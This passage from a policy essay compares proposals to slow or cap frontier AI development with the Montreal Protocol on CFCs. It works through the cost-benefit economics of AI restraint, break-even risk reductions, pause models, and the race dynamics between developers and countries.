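Current proposals for restraint on AI would slow, cap or set conditions on the development of the most capable systems. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan to slow the approach to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, so that it takes perhaps a decade instead of a year. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Governments would raise the cap in steps as agreed conditions were met, such as a finding by a council of experts that the risk had fallen. AI would still progress under such a cap, because developers would find better data and more efficient training methods.

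### The ozone comparison

People who write about AI treaties cite the Montreal Protocol mostly for its design and less for the economics behind it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the treaty's success to a clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives and financial help for developing countries. It predicts that AI will be harder to govern because development moves faster, the actors are more varied and the competition is more immediate. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) attributes the treaty's success to its clearly defined scope, and recommends that AI summits keep a core track for advanced AI alone.

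In *The Architecture of the Threshold*, Baxter proposes a treaty modeled on the Montreal Protocol that would cap the size of AI training runs. He thinks inspectors could verify it because advanced chips are physical, expensive and made in few places. Aaron Scher is more cautious in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* He lists the CFC ban among several precedents, but warns against concluding that governments already know how to stop the development of superintelligence.

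Finke examined the ozone agreements and seven other treaties and found that none sets conditions for the whole treaty to lapse. This hardly mattered for CFCs, because nobody wanted them back once substitutes did the same job. A cap on AI would cost more the longer it lasted, so governments would want to know before signing how it could end.

### What safety might be worth

Some philosophers and economists have applied the regulators' method to AI. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 percent risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 percent risk of full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade if it is constant. Shulman and Thornley count only disasters that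 kill at least 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1 percent.

They propose a package of precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and assume it would lower the risk of such a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Valued at $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, those lives are worth $646 billion. With the inputs they consider more reasonable (a 0.5-point reduction in risk, $11.8 million a life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

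Discounting matters much less for AI than it did for CFCs. About 80 percent of the American years of life saved would go to people alive in 2025, whereas people already alive accounted for 2 percent of the extra deaths in EPA's forecast. Raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 percent lowers Shulman and Thornley's benefit by about a third, while raising it from 2 to 6 percent lowered the value of the deaths that the CFC treaty would prevent by more than 90 percent.

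However, the package contains almost no restraint. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion would go to AI safety research and governance. Shulman and Thornley mention slowing dangerous technologies only later, among measures that voters might reject as too great a burden on the present generation. Their argument for cheap precautions is good, but it does not show that slowing AI would pass the same test.

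Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much a country should spend on making it safer. In the model of Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a period of about ten years. At the end of it, AI either kills everyone or does not. Spending a share x of income lowers the risk as follows:

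Risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αx)]

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α is how effective the spending is. Jones's main case has a 1 percent risk, half of it removable, and assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Over 10 million runs with randomly chosen inputs, optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and in a third of the runs it was best to spend nothing.

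These shares look too high even on Jones's own value of life. He values removing a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000 per person, so removing a third of that risk is worth about $33,000. With GDP per head at about $86,000, spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years costs about $136,000. The model appears to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption, which makes safety spending look about ten times as worthwhile as it is. With consistent units, the main case would justify no spending. Spending could still be justified if the risk is higher or the money more effective. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

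Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised other objections in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. Jones had justified his approach partly by citing the pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Lashkari replied that Covid deaths were visible and the costs well defined, while the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what spending would achieve. He questioned the surveys, since the wording of a question can change the answers, and pointed out that Jones treats the probability as known. Someone who dislikes unknown odds might plan for the worst plausible risk, which favors more spending, but the same caution about whether the spending works favors less.

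Lashkari's most important point for restraint is that Jones treats safety spending as separate from the pace of AI, while most actual proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. The cost of those proposals then includes whatever people lose by getting advanced AI later.

### What people would lose by waiting

In an earlier model, Jones assumed that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He found that if AI also lowers mortality, fairly large risks can be worth taking. An online extension of this model, *'The AI Dilemma'*, allows the economy to grow even without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks.

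The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Counting only the interests of people now alive, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many settings of his model, though, he recommends reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

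Such a result can come from simple arithmetic. Suppose a person has 40 years left and would live another 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Even with a 97 percent risk of immediate death, pursuing superintelligence would give that person 42 expected years, slightly more than the original 40. But the same calculation would justify killing 97 percent of humanity to give everyone else 1,400 years, which very few people would accept. Expected years of life are therefore a poor guide to risks this large. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent.

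A more moderate conclusion follows if people can learn about the danger as they go. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, found that it is then best to adopt a new technology gradually, with adoption speeding up over time. This economic argument for slowing does not require anyone to know the risk in advance, but some sign of the harm must appear while it is still small.

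### A break-even example

A government that doesn't know how far restraint would lower the risk can still work out how far it would have to. If restraint costs C in lost output, N is the population and V the value of a statistical life, restraint breaks even when the risk of death falls by

C / (N × V)

Multiplying an American population of 330 million by $11.8 million a life, the Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, gives about $3,900 trillion, so lowering everyone's risk of death by one percentage point is worth about $39 trillion. On the cost side, 1 percent of American GDP is about $310 billion, according to Gilson (2026), an article for Stanford's business school on Jones's work. The table assumes that the catastrophe would kill every American, and it leaves out discounting.

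| Assumed cost of restraint | Total cost | Break-even fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of GDP for one year | $0.31 trillion | 0.008 points (1 in 12,600) |
| 1 percent of GDP for ten years | $3.1 trillion | 0.08 points (1 in 1,260) |
| 10 percent of GDP for ten years | $31 trillion | 0.8 points (1 in 126) |
| Growth of 2 percent a year instead of 10 percent, for ten years | $197 trillion | 5 points (1 in 20) |

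The last row assumes that AI would produce the growth in Jones's earlier model and that restraint would prevent all of it. Even so, the row understates the loss, because output would still be lower after the ten years ended. The method is also less certain here, because researchers typically ask what people would pay to avoid a risk of around 1 in 10,000, and people may not pay at the same rate to avoid a risk 500 times larger.

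The required reduction in risk also depends on the value assigned to a life. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts the cost of human extinction at $543.5 trillion worldwide. That is the average of two figures, one of which comes from the legal scholar Richard Posner and values a life at $50,000. At Posner's value, restraint that cost 1 percent of GDP for ten years would have to lower the risk by 19 percentage points instead of 0.08. But American agencies use far higher values, so this is a weak reason to doubt the table.

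Whether restraint passes the cost-benefit test depends far more on the risk it would remove. On the second row's figures, restraint would need to remove less than a fiftieth of a 5 percent risk to pass, but four-fifths of a 0.1 percent risk. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 2,000 should reject the policy on these figures, even if it would eliminate the risk.

### Where the fall in risk comes from

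EPA could calculate the corresponding number for CFCs with its chain of models, and some measurements supported each step. The errors were large, but Moore's ratio of about 100 to 1 was high enough to allow for them.

Researchers have begun to build models of AI restraint that are similar in form to the CFC analysis. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) compares a race between a leader and a follower with a pause that both observe. The two columns use different lengths for the takeoff, the period in which AI advances from its present level at full speed.

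| Policy | Risk of catastrophe, 18-month takeoff | Risk of catastrophe, 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 80 percent | 87 percent |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7 percent | 26.1 percent |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3 percent | 10.3 percent |

In the AI model with the shorter takeoff, a 24-month pause lowers the risk by 73 percentage points, about 900 times the reduction needed to justify losing 1 percent of GDP for ten years. Another year of pause lowers it by only 4.4 points. The first step in controlling CFCs also brought most of the benefit. But the levels of risk in the AI model depend on hazard targets that its builders chose and held fixed. These results assume that racing is extremely dangerous and that safety research works, and both assumptions are disputed.

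*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) focuses on the timing of a pause. It measures danger as a cumulative hazard H, where the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−H). Pausing for one month at the start lowers H by 0.117, which would raise a 50 percent chance of survival to about 56 percent. If researchers spend that month on safety, using the computing power that would have gone into building stronger models, H falls by 0.255 and the chance rises to about 65 percent. Pausing later helps less. After about month 16, a pause does more harm than good, because the existing model is already dangerous and little risk remains for new knowledge to prevent.

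EPA could be confident that lower CFC emissions meant less chlorine in the stratosphere. For a pause in AI, both the direction and the size of the effect are uncertain. A pause could fail to help if researchers learned little during it, and it could make things worse if the work moved to less careful developers.

### The two cases, input by input

| Input | CFCs in 1987 and 1988 | Advanced AI in 2026 |
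|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | Every run of the standard test case gave some ozone loss | Experts' estimates run from negligible to near certain |
| Cost of restraint | About $21 billion up to 2075 | Unknown, and possibly a large share of future growth |
| Substitutes | Expected within about six years, at a higher price | Narrower systems for some tasks, none known for general ability |
| Measurement | Kilograms of gas and the amount of ozone overhead | Computing power, but not danger |

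People disagree much more about how likely serious harm from AI is than they did about harm from ozone loss. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a recent book's claim that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction, and adds that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* rejects scenarios of a "fast takeoff", in which AI quickly surpasses people by a wide margin. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* dismisses runaway AI as a staple of science fiction and argues that governments cannot ban something that does not exist.

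Surveys cannot settle this. Shulman and Thornley rely on them but concede that machine-learning researchers gave implausibly different answers when the questions changed slightly. They also note that AI has advanced faster than almost everyone forecast. That is a reason to distrust confident predictions of slow progress, but it reveals little about whether the resulting AI will be dangerous.

Views about how fast AI will develop affect the policy almost as much as views about its danger. If development takes decades, governments can adopt AI gradually and tighten the rules when they see harm. If the decisive part takes a year, as the people behind the plan in Axios fear, evidence of harm may come too late. CFCs posed a similar problem for a different reason, since slow chemistry delayed the damage. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress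 on global rules may become politically possible only after a crisis. The ozone treaty is a partial counterexample, since governments agreed to cuts before scientists had explained the Antarctic hole.

CFCs cooled cars and cleaned circuit boards, and doing without them mostly cost money. But if advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it would mean that more people die. About 3 million Americans die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 300,000 deaths. To save as many lives, restraint would have to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.09 percentage points. This comparison doesn't put a dollar value on life, so objections to pricing lives don't apply to it. The required reduction is still small compared with a 5 percent risk, but it grows with every year of delay and every disease that AI might cure.

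Substitutes for CFCs may have been less certain in 1987 than people now remember. *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* disputes the common claim that ozone was an easy problem because alternatives already existed. According to the paper, the treaty set end-dates first and allowed small amounts for essential uses that had no alternative, under time limits and independent review. An AI agreement could include similar exemptions, for instance by exempting a medical system from a training cap. It would be harder to find a substitute for general ability than for CFCs, because the same ability makes an AI system both useful and dangerous, while refrigerators could keep food cold without destroying ozone.

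Officials could count CFCs by the kilogram and weight each gas by the ozone it destroyed. Computing power is the nearest equivalent for AI, but the weight given to each unit would have to keep changing as training becomes more efficient, and a fixed cap would permit more capable systems each year. Finke sees a general conflict between conditions that governments can verify and conditions that track the real danger. A calendar date is easy to verify but doesn't measure safety. An expert finding that AI is safe enough would track the danger more closely, but governments could disagree with it and companies would have strong reasons to influence it.

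### Slowing alone

Acting alone on CFCs made sense for the US because each kilogram it cut did some good whatever other countries did. EPA estimated that if only the US acted, the country's benefits would still be about 65 times its costs. Whether one AI developer's restraint would similarly help regardless of what others do depends on how the risks from different developers combine.

Suppose first that each developer adds its own risk. If two companies each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 9.75 percent. If one of them stops, it falls to 5 percent. That reduction is very large by the standard of the break-even table, but it disappears if the other company speeds up and its risk rises to 10 percent.

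Now suppose that only the first company to build superintelligence matters. The chance of catastrophe is 5 percent if a careful leader finishes first and 10 percent if a careless rival does. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of finishing first, the total risk is 6 percent. If the leader slows down and its chance falls to 40 percent, the total risk rises to 8 percent. Even if extra care made the leader's system perfectly safe, the total risk would be 6 percent, no lower than before.

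Companies follow the second line of reasoning. Gilson reports that AI executives have voiced concern about moving too fast but have powerful incentives to continue. Jones calls this a prisoner's dilemma in which each laboratory thinks that slowing down would change nothing and that it may be safer than its rivals, which cannot be true of them all. Shulman and Thornley add that, other things being equal, the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to deploy a dangerous system.

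The race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) may not benefit even the firms in it. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race once the market exceeds a certain size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. This is presumably because a firm that drops out still faces the danger its rivals create. The University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, where the research comes from, summarizes two of the remedies: fewer competitors, with enough support to pursue safety as well as speed, and a public project that puts safety first. A country could adopt either without a treaty, though neither would bind a foreign rival.

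The best argument for slowing alone is that a leader can delay somewhat and still stay ahead. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so American developers could spend part of that time on safety. Slowing the leader would also slow the follower, because *Agreements Have a Clock* attributes about 81 percent of the follower's early progress to the spread of the leader's advances. But this argument supports a delay of months, not the decade that some people want, unless China slowed as well.

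A joint slowdown would therefore have different benefits from an American one, whereas a treaty on CFCs mainly added to the benefits of American controls. The plan in Axios is for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. In The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), the columnist Martin Wolf favors a pact between the two countries because it would make everyone more secure, but he expects the attempt to regulate AI to fail. That September, leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed this but wanted practical measures (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*). Tech Policy Press' *After Paris What Future AI Summits Must Learn from Climate Change* warns of a repeat of Kyoto, which Americans resented because it exempted China.

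An AI pact would also be more fragile than the ozone treaty, because a single developer outside it could undo all of it by building the system the others had given up. A country outside the CFC limits did harm only in proportion to its emissions. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause but less than six months two years into it, so the temptation to break the agreement grows while everyone keeps to it. Finke notes that one company built a frontier data center in about four months, and suggests requiring governments to give four months' notice before withdrawing.

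The threat of domestic controls helped the CFC negotiations because it gave American producers a reason to want foreign firms under the same limits. A company that expects no limits at home has much less to gain from a treaty. If Congress were close to passing limits on AI training, the largest American developers might become the strongest supporters of a treaty, even if they thought it was a mistake for the US to slow down alone.
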